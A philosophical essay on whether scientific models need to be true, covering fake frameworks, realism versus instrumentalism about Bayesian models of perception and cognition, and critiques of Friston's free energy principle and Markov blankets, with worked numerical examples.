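Many philosophers think a theory must be empirically adequate before anyone considers its uses. This means that most of its claims about observable things, or at least the central ones, are about right. Realists require this because a theory with false consequences can't be true. Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, makes empirical adequacy the aim of science. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that neither side has a good reason to require it for every job. A theory used for one job doesn't have to be good at others, just as a person who wants to cut bread doesn't need a Swiss Army knife, which costs more than a bread knife and cuts bread less well.

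One purpose of a model is to help people understand something. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, with electrons circling a nucleus like planets, implies that every atom should collapse almost at once. Students can still learn from it that an atom's positive charge sits in a small centre. They can also learn from its failure that atoms can't work the way it describes.

George Akerlof's model of the used-car market is also wrong but instructive. Suppose the values of used cars are spread evenly between nothing and £10,000, and only the sellers know what each car is worth. Buyers will offer the average, £5,000. Owners of better cars then refuse to sell, so the average value of the remaining cars falls to £2,500, and buyers lower their offers to match. This continues until nobody sells a car. People do buy used cars, so the model fails as a prediction. But it shows what would happen if the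 sellers' private knowledge were the only thing affecting the market, and therefore why a law that made sellers disclose faults might help.

The other job is managing the world. The economist David Hendry, for example, recommends false models for some economic forecasts because the real causes change quickly and unpredictably. Suppose inflation has stayed around 2 per cent for years and suddenly settles at 6. A forecaster whose model still includes the old causes may predict a return to 2 per cent every quarter and be wrong by four points each time. A forecaster who predicts that each quarter will be the same as the last is wrong by four points once and then right, without knowing what causes inflation. But the second model would be no use to a central bank that wanted to know what would happen if it raised interest rates.

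Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright still think truth matters. A doctor who needs facts about invisible microbes to cure a stomach ache must get them right. Their standard is that a theory must be right enough about whatever it needs to get right for the job. They admit that this is trivial, but it is hard to apply. Before people act on a theory, they need some reason to believe it will be right about the relevant facts, and its success with other facts is often the best reason they have.

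Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright answer that people can rely on experience with similar jobs, build prototypes, leave a margin of safety and keep checking. This is sensible advice for bridges and quarterly forecasts, but it helps less with the climate of 2100 or an accident at a nuclear reactor, where nobody can try the theory out first. People then have to ask how well the theory has done elsewhere and whether it works for the right reasons. Since they don't know exactly what they will need the theory to do, they may have good reason to want one that works for many purposes.

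### Fake frameworks

Members of the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to reasoning better, have debated a more personal version of this question. In *In praise of fake frameworks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Valentine recommends using "fake frameworks", ways of seeing the world that are probably or obviously wrong in some important respect. One example is the division of people into introverts and extroverts. Psychologists have found that many of the traits involved go together, but people don't seem to fall into two separate groups. Valentine advises assuming that the division is false and using it anyway, inside a mental "sandbox" where everything counts as made up. People can then draw on what they half know about others without taking it as established.

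Valentine's best example is aikido, a Japanese martial art. The teachers told students to "extend ki", a kind of energy that isn't part of physics. Valentine went along with it and learned to do things that took over a decade to explain in terms of body mechanics. A reader asked whether the idea of ki had helped, or whether Valentine had only needed to pretend to believe in it to train with those teachers. Valentine thought it had helped, and compared it to a choir teacher telling singers to imagine landing on a high note from above. Notes aren't literally high or low, but singers who imagine this seem to do something useful with their throats.

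In *Frames in context*, Richard Ngo argues that almost every model of everyday life is only partly true. Darwin's original theory had gaps and mistakes but was far better than its rivals, so calling it true or false isn't much use. Ngo also doubts that models can be adequately ranked on a single scale of truth. He imagines an economist who correctly predicts the effects of many climate policies, and an environmentalist who makes a few large predictions, such as that none of those policies will be enough. The economist may have the better record, but the environmentalist thinks most of the economist's predictions were about irrelevant questions.

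Ngo's partial solution is to treat models like traders who bet on predictions. Someone who pays 90p for a ticket worth £1 if an expected event happens can gain only 10p, while someone who pays 10p for the same kind of ticket on an unlikely event can gain 90p. This stops people from building a good record by predicting the obvious. It doesn't settle which questions are worth betting on, and Ngo would have models compete over values and decisions as well. He adds that a person's factual claims and values often rest on the same basic concepts, so it is hard to change one without the other. If so, someone who tries out a framework in Valentine's sandbox for its predictions may come away with its values too.

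Valentine admits that how to use false frameworks without harming one's other beliefs is an open question, and reports having once clung to every framework that came along. Newtonian mechanics is one of the easy cases because, although it is false, physicists can use relativity to calculate its error, which for the energy of an airliner in flight is less than one part in a trillion. Aikido students could not calculate the error in ki, but they could find out within seconds whether a technique worked by trying to throw a partner. The Enneagram, which sorts people into nine personality types, is riskier. Valentine doubts that the types correspond to anything real, but credits the Enneagram with revealing that a father's sternness was a form of affection. That may well be true, but Valentine would need evidence from outside the Enneagram to know it, such as how the father behaved when his child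 was in trouble.

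## Bayesian models of the mind

Bayesian models of the mind describe perception and reasoning as calculations with probabilities. Some of these models predict people's behaviour very well, but it is much less clear whether people's brains perform these calculations. Cognitive scientists can use the models without settling that question, just as aikido students could use the idea of ki whether or not ki existed.

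The models take their name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister. Bayes' rule gives the confidence a person should have in a hypothesis *h* after seeing some data *d*:

P(*h*|*d*) = P(*d*|*h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*).

P(*h*) is the prior, the person's confidence in *h* before seeing the data. P(*d*|*h*) is the likelihood, or how probable the data would be if *h* were true. The result, P(*h*|*d*), is the posterior. Dividing by P(*d*) makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

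Zednik and Jäkel give a simple example in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*. People sort white bars on a screen into two categories, A and B. Half the bars belong to A and average 10 centimetres in length, and half belong to B and average 12. The lengths in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A bar of 11.5 centimetres is about 2.7 times as likely to come from B as from A, so the posterior probability of B is 2.7/3.7, or 73 per cent. To make as few mistakes as possible, a person should answer "B" for every bar longer than 11 centimetres. If three-quarters of the bars belonged to B, the best cutoff would drop to about 10.45 centimetres.

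In Bayesian models of perception, the inference is unconscious. A shaded disc on a page could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and people usually see a bump. The Bayesian explanation is that the visual system has a prior that favours light from overhead.

### Marr's three levels

The vision researcher David Marr argued in 1982 that researchers should analyse an information-processing system at three levels. At the computational level, they ask what the system does and why that suits its task. At the algorithmic level, they ask what steps it goes through, and at the implementational level, they ask which physical parts carry out those steps.

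The computational-level answer is that people divide the bars at 11 centimetres because this minimises mistakes. They might work out two posteriors for each bar and choose the larger, or they might remember a length of 11 centimetres and compare each bar with it, without using probabilities. Both algorithms produce the same answers, and neurons could presumably carry out either. Much of the dispute over Bayesian models is about how to choose between such alternatives when the behaviour looks the same.

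### Combining sight and touch

The best-known success of these models concerns people who see and feel an object at once. Suppose sight and touch each give an estimate of its height, with independent errors. The variance, which measures how widely the estimates scatter, is 1 for sight and 4 for touch. If a person gives sight the weight *w* and touch the weight 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is

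*w*² + 4(1 − *w*)².

The combined variance is smallest when 2*w* = 8(1 − *w*), so the ideal weights are 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. The variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than for sight alone, even though touch is much less precise. In general, each sense should get a weight inversely proportional to its variance. If the errors follow a bell curve and the prior favours no height over any other, this weighted average is also the height with the highest posterior probability.

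Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people combine sight and touch optimally. Observers judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, which they saw through stereo glasses and felt with a finger and thumb. Devices attached to the finger and thumb pushed back, so the experimenters could make the ridge look one height and feel another.

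Observers first compared pairs of ridges using only one sense. By touch, they could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height. By sight, they needed a difference of 4 per cent when the picture was clear, but 20 per cent when the experimenters had scattered its dots most heavily in depth. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of each sense's estimates, so they determine the ideal weight for sight, which is about 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest.

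Observers then used both senses on ridges whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres. If a ridge looked 58 millimetres tall and felt 52, someone who weighted the two senses ideally should judge it as tall as an ordinary ridge of about 57 millimetres when the picture was clear, and about 53 when it was noisiest. Ernst and Banks found that judgements shifted from sight towards touch much as predicted as the picture got noisier. Observers also detected smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone, and the improvement was about as large as predicted.

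This is impressive because the weights were predicted from the one-sense trials, not chosen to fit the final results. The noise also changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have adjusted to it within the one second they had with each ridge. But the group was small (Ernst and Banks thank four observers), and the conflicts between the senses were never large. Ernst and Banks suggest that people might ignore one sense if the two disagreed badly. Their calculation also assumed a flat prior, so the experiment is evidence about how people combine uncertain information, but not evidence that they have priors.

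### The argument from success

Realists about Bayesian models think that the mind goes through something like the process a successful model describes. They borrow the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. If electrons didn't exist, it would be a miracle that theories about them made so many accurate predictions, so the best explanation is that the theories are at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, when people behave as a Bayesian model predicts, the best explanation is that they have something like its priors and likelihoods, and combine them in something like the way it describes.

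The philosopher Michael Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* gives the most detailed recent defence of this view. One of his best examples is about how people keep track of their position from their own movement. When people try to reach a remembered spot this way in virtual reality, they often go too far. Psychologists used to explain this by supposing that people lose track of part of the distance as they go. Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed instead that people have a prior favouring slow speeds, so they underestimate how far they have travelled.

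The explanations differ over what should happen when the speed of the passing ground is harder to see. Suppose the Bayesian model's prior for speed is centred on zero and has a variance of 9. If the variance of the visual information is 1, the estimated speed is 9/10 of the real speed, and a person who wants to travel 10 metres will go about 11.1. If the variance is 3, the estimate is only 9/12 of the real speed, and the person will go about 13.3 metres. The leaky-bucket model gives no reason for a difference. When experimenters made the speed harder to see by putting fewer objects on the ground, people overshot more. The Bayesian model also explains why people stop short of very distant targets, because it includes their growing uncertainty about where they are.

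Rescorla also argues from the way priors seem to change. In a study by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts drifted towards the average distance for that session, even though they got no feedback after a few practice trials. A realist can explain this easily, because a prior that adapts to recent distances would pull each estimate towards their average. If the model were only a summary of which responses follow which stimuli, it would give no obvious reason for the responses to change in this way.

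These results support realism better than the ridge experiment does, because the Bayesian model succeeded where a specific rival, the leaky bucket model, failed. However, they don't rule out other rivals.

### The same behaviour without the calculation

Instrumentalists use Bayesian models to predict behaviour, or as a benchmark for how well anyone could do a task, without believing that the mind contains priors and posteriors. The philosopher Ned Block supports this view with an experiment on pea plants. Each plant's roots were divided between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Decision theory, on suitable assumptions, also recommends avoiding risk when the safe option provides enough and taking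 risks when it doesn't. Block doubts that pea plants, which have no nervous system, represent probabilities.

Rescorla replies that nobody has a Bayesian model of root growth, with definite priors and accurate predictions, comparable to the models of perception. This is true and makes the plants a poor parallel. But Block needs them only to show that evolution can produce sensible responses to risk that don't involve calculating probabilities, and they seem to show that.

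*How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2014) discusses a more direct challenge from Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian. They point out that anything that can select the right weights, even a lookup table, will combine cues as well as a Bayesian observer. Ernst and Banks used four levels of visual noise, so a table with four weights could have reproduced their results.

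Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain could find the weights for sight and touch without calculating any variances. One group of neurons would respond to seen heights and another to felt heights, with each neuron responding most strongly to a particular height. A clear picture would produce a sharp peak of activity in the visual group, and a noisy one would produce a broad hump. If the brain multiplied the two groups' patterns together, the result would peak closer to the peak of the sharper pattern.

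It is unclear whether this supports the instrumentalist. Rescorla requires only that some physical state of the brain encode the probabilities, and the width of the hump could do that. The brain doesn't have to list them explicitly, which would be impossible for a quantity with infinitely many possible values. This makes realism more plausible, but also weaker than the claim that the brain does algebra. The lookup table is still an alternative, since nothing in it needs to encode how uncertain either sense is.

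Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that realists about Bayesian models have overlooked other ways of handling uncertainty. One is imprecise probability, which can represent a person's confidence as a range, such as 40 to 70 per cent, rather than a single number. Colombo and his co-authors don't think the Bayesian approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives, and they consider it debatable whether the evidence favours it overall. They suspect that many scientists choose it partly because statistics and machine learning supply many ready-made tools for it. They therefore recommend staying agnostic about whether the models are true.

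Bayesian models are also flexible, which makes a good fit less surprising. When someone lifts two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. A prior that larger things weigh more seems to predict the opposite, but researchers found a Bayesian model that explains the effect by assuming that people estimate relative densities. Mandelbaum has argued that people update their beliefs in a thoroughly un-Bayesian way, and Haydar (2025) replies in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* that this behaviour is compatible with Bayesian accounts. Such replies may well be right, but if researchers can always find a suitable prior afterwards, finding one is weak evidence that anybody has it.

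None of this matters to a company that makes surgical simulators and only wants to use Ernst and Banks's formula to decide how precise the touch feedback has to be.

### Jones and Love's complaint

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object to models that explain behaviour from rational principles alone and ignore how the mind works. They compare this approach to behaviourism, which studied stimuli and responses and set aside what happened in between. Showing only that people sort bars optimally doesn't explain how they do it, why they get tired, or what goes wrong after a brain injury.

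Nick Chater and other Bayesian modellers replied that the extreme position, which Jones and Love call Bayesian Fundamentalism, was "purely a construct of Jones & Love's imagination". Griffiths and colleagues (2010) call their strategy "function-first". They start with the problem the mind has to solve, then look for the psychological and neural processes that solve it. Zednik and Jäkel similarly see Bayesian models as the first step in reverse-engineering the mind, as an engineer might work out what an unfamiliar machine is for before opening it.

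When people see a random number before they estimate something, such as the distance from Los Angeles to San Francisco, their estimates tend to be too close to that number. Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile this irrational bias, called anchoring, with Bayesian models. Calculating a posterior exactly can take an impossible amount of computation, so statisticians often start from an arbitrary guess and move towards better ones in small random steps. Under this proposal, people do something similar, starting from the number they have just seen, and if they stop early, their estimates are still too close to it. This explains why anchoring gets worse when people are in a hurry or have something else to think about, which the ideal Bayesian model alone could not explain.

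Zednik and Jäkel point out that this strategy doesn't require the algorithm to resemble Bayes' rule. In research on how people sort things into categories, psychologists compared several algorithms from artificial intelligence and statistics with people's answers. The one that seemed most plausible approximates the ideal answers without representing every hypothesis and its probability. In this case the Bayesian model was useful for finding hypotheses about mechanisms. This answers Jones and Love's complaint about the research programme, but the complaint still applies to a particular model if its makers never go on to look for a mechanism.

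### Black boxes and beliefs

Williams and Drayson argue in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* that whether a model is mechanistic is a separate question from whether to believe it. A black-box model relates inputs to outputs and leaves out what happens in between, while a mechanistic model includes it. On their view, Jones and Love's complaint does not apply to instrumentalists as such, and proposing a mechanism does not make someone a realist. The examples below show the four combinations for sight and touch.

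| | Realist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | People really do rely on each sense according to its reliability, by whatever means | The formula predicts people's judgements, and nobody needs to believe more than that |
| Mechanistic model | Neurons encode how uncertain each sense is, and combine the information | It is useful to talk as if neurons encoded uncertainty |

Williams and Drayson think philosophers confuse the two questions partly because they assume that only mechanisms explain anything. Biology has good counterexamples, such as the explanation for why some cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years. Biologists point out that these periods are prime numbers, so the cicadas rarely coincide with other creatures that have cycles of their own. A 12-year cicada would meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, but a 13-year cicada would meet it only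 once in 52 years. A person can accept this explanation without knowing the mechanism cicadas use to count the years.

Marr's levels cause similar confusion. A computational-level description of the bar task fits many algorithms, but there can still be a fact about which one people use. Someone can believe that people divide the bars at 11 centimetres because this reduces mistakes, without specifying the algorithm.

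Rescorla, however, defines an instrumentalist as someone who takes only the relation between inputs and outputs seriously, so a black-box realist would probably count as an instrumentalist by his definition. The disagreement is therefore partly over labels. Williams and Drayson's distinction is still useful, because Ernst and Banks's experiment is good evidence that people rely more on whichever sense is more reliable, but much weaker evidence about how they do it.

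### What a fitted prior measures

Researchers can rarely observe a prior, so they usually infer it by finding the one that makes a model fit people's answers. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026), in *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*, show that this inference can be misleading when people have to think of the hypotheses themselves.

They worked out the mathematics in an earlier conference paper. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, imagine a learner who first thinks of a few hypotheses and then applies Bayes' rule to those alone. Let *p*(*h*) be how plausible the learner finds a hypothesis and *q*(*h*) the probability of thinking of it. The learner's answers will then look approximately like Bayesian inference with a prior proportional to

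*p*(*h*) × *q*(*h*).

Suppose two rules are equally plausible and fit the evidence equally well, but the first has a 0.1 probability of coming to mind and the second has a 0.4 probability. A researcher who fits an ordinary Bayesian model will estimate priors of 0.2 and 0.8, and may conclude that people find the second rule four times as plausible. If a hint makes the first rule as easy to think of as the second, both estimated priors will become 0.5, even though people's opinions of the rules haven't changed.

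Bonawitz and Griffiths asked 40 students to discover why some blocks lit up when they touched others. The hidden rule was that stronger blocks lit weaker ones. Beforehand, half the students read a story in which teachers could predict which child would win a game by lining the children up by height. The others read a version about shirt colour. The height story made students more likely to come up with answers that fitted the rule. But when the experimenters gave students a list of possible rules to rate, the story no longer made a difference.

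A researcher who ignored how people come up with hypotheses would need a different prior for each of the two tasks, even though the people and blocks were the same. In the 2026 article, Bonawitz and Griffiths report three experiments whose results a Bayesian model with a fixed prior could not explain.

This is a problem for realists who infer a person's prior directly from a model that fits. It also weakens the argument from changing priors, at least for reasoning, since an apparent change of prior may only mean that a hypothesis has become easier to think of. It is less clear that this applies to perception, where people don't have to think of possible heights before they judge a ridge. It also doesn't count against Bayesian models in general, because the learner in Bonawitz and Griffiths's own model uses Bayes' rule to evaluate whatever hypotheses come to mind.

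### Evidence that could settle it

To tell whether a model is a true description or a useful tool, researchers can change one part of the task and see whether people adjust as they would if the model's parts were real. Another close fit in familiar conditions can't distinguish the two. Someone who had learned four weights for four levels of noise would have no weight stored for a fifth level, whereas someone who kept track of each sense's uncertainty should choose nearly the right weight on the first trial. Similarly, people who have learned how common each category of bar is, and separately how blurred the screen can be, should be able to use both in a combination they haven't seen before. If they need more practice, they probably learned responses rather than probabilities.

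Researchers also have to compare Bayesian models with serious rivals. *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* describes a study in which people estimated the probabilities of stimuli in a sequence. The researchers compared three Bayesian models with three versions of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which the learning rate did not depend on a person's confidence. A Bayesian model fitted people's estimates best. This is some evidence that people learn less from a surprise when they are already confident, though a Rescorla-Wagner rule with an adjustable learning rate might have fitted as well.

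Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose that people's mental algorithms explicitly use Bayes' rule, a claim that experiments could refute. They want psychologists to choose simple tasks with many conditions. For example, people could judge which way a striped patch tilts under 64 conditions, combining four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. A model that imitates Bayes' rule in a few of these conditions is unlikely to do so in all of them.

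So far the most relevant evidence concerns how confident people are in what they see. If they use Bayes' rule, their confidence should match the posterior probability that they are right. The main alternative is that they base their confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence, without calculating probabilities. Xue and Rahnev report that several comparisons, including two of their own, favour the alternative. They call these findings preliminary and add that even repeated failures wouldn't refute Bayesian models at the computational level, since such models could still explain why it makes sense for people to behave as they do.

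Recordings from the brain can help too, but only if they exclude other explanations. Some neuroscientists take a certain kind of variability in neurons' firing as a sign of Bayesian inference, because it would let the brain carry out Bayes' rule easily, by adding up activity. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis object that non-Bayesian processes are consistent with the same variability. An intervention would be more convincing. Suppose researchers could find the activity that is supposed to encode visual uncertainty, and broaden it without changing the picture or the height a person sees. A realist should then predict that the person will start to rely more on touch.

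## The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle from mathematics related to that of Bayesian models, and he applies it to all living things. Researchers can describe an experiment that would count against a Bayesian model of sight and touch, but many critics doubt that any experiment could count against the free energy principle. Some philosophers answer that the principle is a tool, and that people who ask whether it is true have misunderstood it.

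According to the principle, anything that maintains itself in a changing environment behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The argument starts from the fact that organisms survive only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, and a person's body temperature has to stay near 36.5°C. In this theory, a sensation's "surprise" is how improbable it is for that kind of creature, not how surprised the creature feels. To survive, an organism must keep its surprise low on average.

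Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, give the formula for variational free energy:

*F* = ∫ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*y*,*x*)] d*x*.

Here *y* is what the organism senses and *x* is the hidden cause of the sensation. The generative model, *p*(*y*,*x*), gives the probability of each combination of cause and sensation. The organism's current guess, *q*(*x*), gives a probability to each possible cause. The integral averages the logarithm over all the causes, weighted by the guess. Since *p*(*y*,*x*) equals *p*(*x*|*y*) × *p*(*y*), the formula splits into two parts:

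*F* = (distance of *q*(*x*) from *p*(*x*|*y*)) − ln *p*(*y*).

The first part measures how far the guess is from the posterior that Bayes' rule would give, and is never negative. The second part, −ln *p*(*y*), is the surprise. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. This is useful because calculating surprise directly means summing over every possible cause of a sensation, and there are usually too many.

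Suppose a fish's generative model gives a probability of 0.88 to being in water with wet gills, 0.02 to water with dry gills, 0.08 to land with dry gills and 0.02 to land with wet gills. The fish's gills are now dry. The total probability of dry gills is 0.1, so the surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the fish's guess is still 90 per cent water, its free energy is about 3.45. Changing the guess to 80 per cent land, the correct posterior, lowers the free energy to 2.30, the lowest any guess can reach while the gills are dry. But the fish can also flop back into the water. Wet gills have a surprise of only 0.11, and with the right guess the free energy falls to that level. In Friston's theory, perception changes the guess and action changes the sensations. He calls this process active inference.

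### Why critics call it untestable

The fish would score differently under a different generative model. A mudskipper, which spends much of its life out of water, would find land much less surprising. This flexibility helps the principle's defenders answer a well-known objection, that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. They can reply that starving in a dark room is a very improbable state for most animals. This reply is reasonable, but as with Bayesian priors, a theorist who can choose the model after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour fit.

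According to the complete class theorem, under certain assumptions, any way of making decisions that minimises some loss function is optimal by Bayesian standards, given some prior. Observing an animal's behaviour therefore can't show that it isn't minimising free energy, unless someone has specified the model beforehand.

The principle also seems to apply to too much. Gomez-Marin (2022) warns that by "seeking to understand everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice." Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg showed that the principle fits the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by opening and closing a valve. Others have applied the principle to the Earth's climate.

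Some critics, however, say that the evidence contradicts the principle, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that no evidence could. Andrews explains this conflict by pointing out that people use "the free energy principle" for both a piece of mathematics and the many theories that scientists have built with it. The mathematics makes no predictions, but some of the theories do, such as that the brain has more connections running from higher areas to lower ones than the other way round.

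### What the mathematics lost on the way

Andrews argues that the mathematics has no empirical content, and supports this by tracing how it moved between fields. In physics, entropy and free energy are properties of things like gases. Physicists had treated a gas's pressure and temperature as physical constraints on its molecules, but in 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed treating them as what somebody knows about the gas. Choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy then becomes a rule of reasoning, because it means assuming no more than the evidence supports.

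Richard Feynman, who devised the diagrams, later described a way to study systems that are too complicated to calculate exactly. A physicist takes a simpler, imaginary system and adjusts it to make the free energy as low as possible, which brings it close to the real one. The imaginary system is only an aid to calculation, but the free energy is a physical quantity. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used the same method in machine learning to approximate probabilities that were too hard to compute, but their free energy was a statistical quantity rather than the energy of a physical system. Friston adopted this statistical version and added equations for how a system changes under random disturbances, which let theorists describe the same process as both inference and motion.

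Andrews concludes that people who look for variational free energy in organisms, as if it were heat, have brought back a physical interpretation that the mathematics had already lost. When programmers "anneal" a statistical model, they raise and lower its "temperature", a parameter that doesn't measure physical heat, to stop the model from settling on a poor answer.

The variety of later uses also supports Andrews's view. Researchers have used the mathematics to model neurons, embryos and societies. They disagree about whether the brain represents the world, and there are both materialist and dualist versions. A single theory that implied all these positions would contradict itself. Andrews would therefore reserve the name "free energy principle" for the mathematics alone, and use "FEP models" for the mathematics together with a construal, the modeller's account of what the mathematics stands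 for.

Researchers can test an FEP model. Thomas Parr and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and the magnetic fields of their brains during a dot-cancellation task. They compared several models by how well each predicted both sets of data, with a penalty for complexity. They found evidence that the coupling between two attention networks changed as people looked around. If they had found no change, they would have had a reason to revise their model, but not to reject the mathematics.

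The history is good evidence that the symbols don't have to stand for anything physical, but it doesn't rule out Friston giving them a new meaning, as Volterra did when he used Lotka's chemical equations for fish. Friston and his colleagues have written that the principle explains how living things resist decay. Andrews replies that only models can explain anything. That is fair about bare equations, but it makes Andrews's view partly a proposal about how people should use the name "free energy principle". It doesn't show that Friston never made a general claim about organisms, or that such a claim would be empty.

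### Whose model it is

The fish example assumed that the fish has a generative model. van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, argues that scientists have run together the models they make of organisms and the models organisms supposedly make of the world. He finds the mistake in a passage that Friston published in 2013, which goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms keep their sensory states from scattering too widely.
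2. Mathematically, this is the same as keeping average surprise low.
3. Low surprise is the same as strong evidence for a statistical model of what causes the sensations.
4. So organisms use their sensations to infer what is going on outside them.

The first three steps show at most that scientists can describe organisms in several equivalent ways. They don't show that organisms do what the last description mentions. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age, so a botanist can use them to work out its age, but the tree doesn't count its rings. Van Es accepts that the connection between rings and years is real, and that organisms have similar connections with their surroundings. He is an instrumentalist only about the models scientists use to describe these connections.

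This seems right, and the Watt governor supports it. If the mathematics alone were enough to show that an organism draws inferences, it would show the same of a steam engine. Claiming that organisms really infer and engines only seem to would require evidence from outside the mathematics.

Van Es also considers the objection that the best explanation of why these models predict behaviour is that organisms use them. He answers that weather models make good predictions too, and nobody thinks the weather uses them. But meteorologists do think their models are right about air pressure, so the comparison is a good reply to the claim that fish consult a model, but a weaker reply to the claim that parts of the model correspond to something in the fish's brain.

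His other main argument is weaker. He holds that a model has to represent something or belong to the human practice of modelling. An organism's internal states do neither, he argues, because they only vary with its surroundings. Andrews objects that many philosophers deny that models must represent. More importantly, a generative model is by definition a probability distribution, so it doesn't matter whether it would also qualify as a scientific model.

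Pisano (2023), in *An Instrumentalist Take on the Models of the Free-Energy Principle*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that these models fail to represent their targets and researchers should treat them as instruments. Suppose someone is bitten by a mosquito and reaches for the repellent. An observer will assume that this person wants to avoid more bites, but the person may not have noticed the bite and may just like the smell. Pisano thinks researchers face the same problem when they try to infer an organism's generative model from its behaviour. They assume that there is one correct answer, so their model has to be isomorphic to the organism's, but their own interests and simplifications make such a match very unlikely.

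The pond example is a good reason for caution, but the argument about isomorphism relies on too strict a standard for representation. London's population has one correct value, but an estimate that is wrong by a thousand is still an estimate of it. Knuuttila likewise objected that isomorphism leaves no room for representing something badly.

### Markov blankets

To apply the principle, a researcher has to say where the organism ends and its environment begins. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, an idea that Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for probabilistic networks. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest of the network irrelevant to predicting it.

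Bruineberg and colleagues adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. Either a burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. If we already know whether the alarm rang and how bad John's tinnitus is, finding out about the cat doesn't help us predict whether he will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore John's Markov blanket. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket around movement includes power surges because they also cause the alarm to ring. If the alarm has rung, learning of a surge makes movement less likely.

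Used in this way, a Markov blanket is a statistical tool rather than a physical boundary. In 2013, however, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that pushed and pulled on their neighbours. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a system and worked out their blanket, which formed a ring around them, rather like a cell membrane. Since then, researchers have used Markov blankets to say where cells, organisms and even minds end. Bruineberg and colleagues call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and complain that researchers conflate the two. They point out that the ring in the soup isn't surprising, since the forces worked only at short range.

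They show the difference with the knee-jerk reflex. Either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from the doctor's hammer can set off the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. Because the hammer and the command can both cause the same thing, the hammer is in the command's Markov blanket. If the blanket were the patient's boundary, the hammer would be part of that boundary. A researcher can avoid this by adding the stretched tendon to the network, between the hammer and the neurons. The tendon then replaces the hammer in the blanket, even though the patient and the hammer are unchanged and only the network has become more detailed.

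This is a strong argument against inferring boundaries directly from the mathematics, but it doesn't rule out using blankets to describe boundaries identified in some other way. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think the distinction between the two blankets is helpful but too sharp, and prefer a continuum from instrumental to ontological readings. Researchers may well work somewhere in between, but they need more evidence the closer they come to claiming that the boundaries are real.

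### The literalist fallacy

In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argue that instrumentalists have misunderstood realism. Instrumentalists point out that organisms don't literally minimise variational free energy or calculate with Bayes' rule, and infer that the models are only useful instruments. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this inference the literalist fallacy, because realists have never required models to be literally true in every detail. Realists can accept frictionless planes as deliberate distortions and still believe what physicists say about falling bodies.

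This is logically correct, but it is less damaging to Bruineberg and colleagues than Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest. Kirchhoff and colleagues accuse them of offering only two options, a harmless statistical tool or a blanket that literally is the boundary, and of overlooking a third, in which the blanket indirectly represents the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues do discuss the third option, under the name of realism. They object that researchers have no principled way to choose which network to use, and therefore which boundary the blanket represents. Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that every model needs interpretation and that interpretation needn't be arbitrary. This is true, but researchers still have to justify their particular choices, such as leaving out the hammer.

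The fallacy is also a mistake in only one argument for instrumentalism, so avoiding it is no reason to be a realist. A realist also needs the idealization to have definite consequences for real systems that could turn out to be false. The Carnot engine, one of Kirchhoff and colleagues' own examples, has such consequences. It is an imaginary heat engine that runs without any waste, which no real engine can do, and physicists use it to work out the highest efficiency that any engine could have. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 40 per cent of the heat into work. A real engine that managed 50 per cent at those temperatures would refute the theory. Kirchhoff and colleagues' closest equivalent is the claim that organisms that keep surprise low will appear to minimise free energy. No organism could violate this claim, because it follows from the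 definitions.

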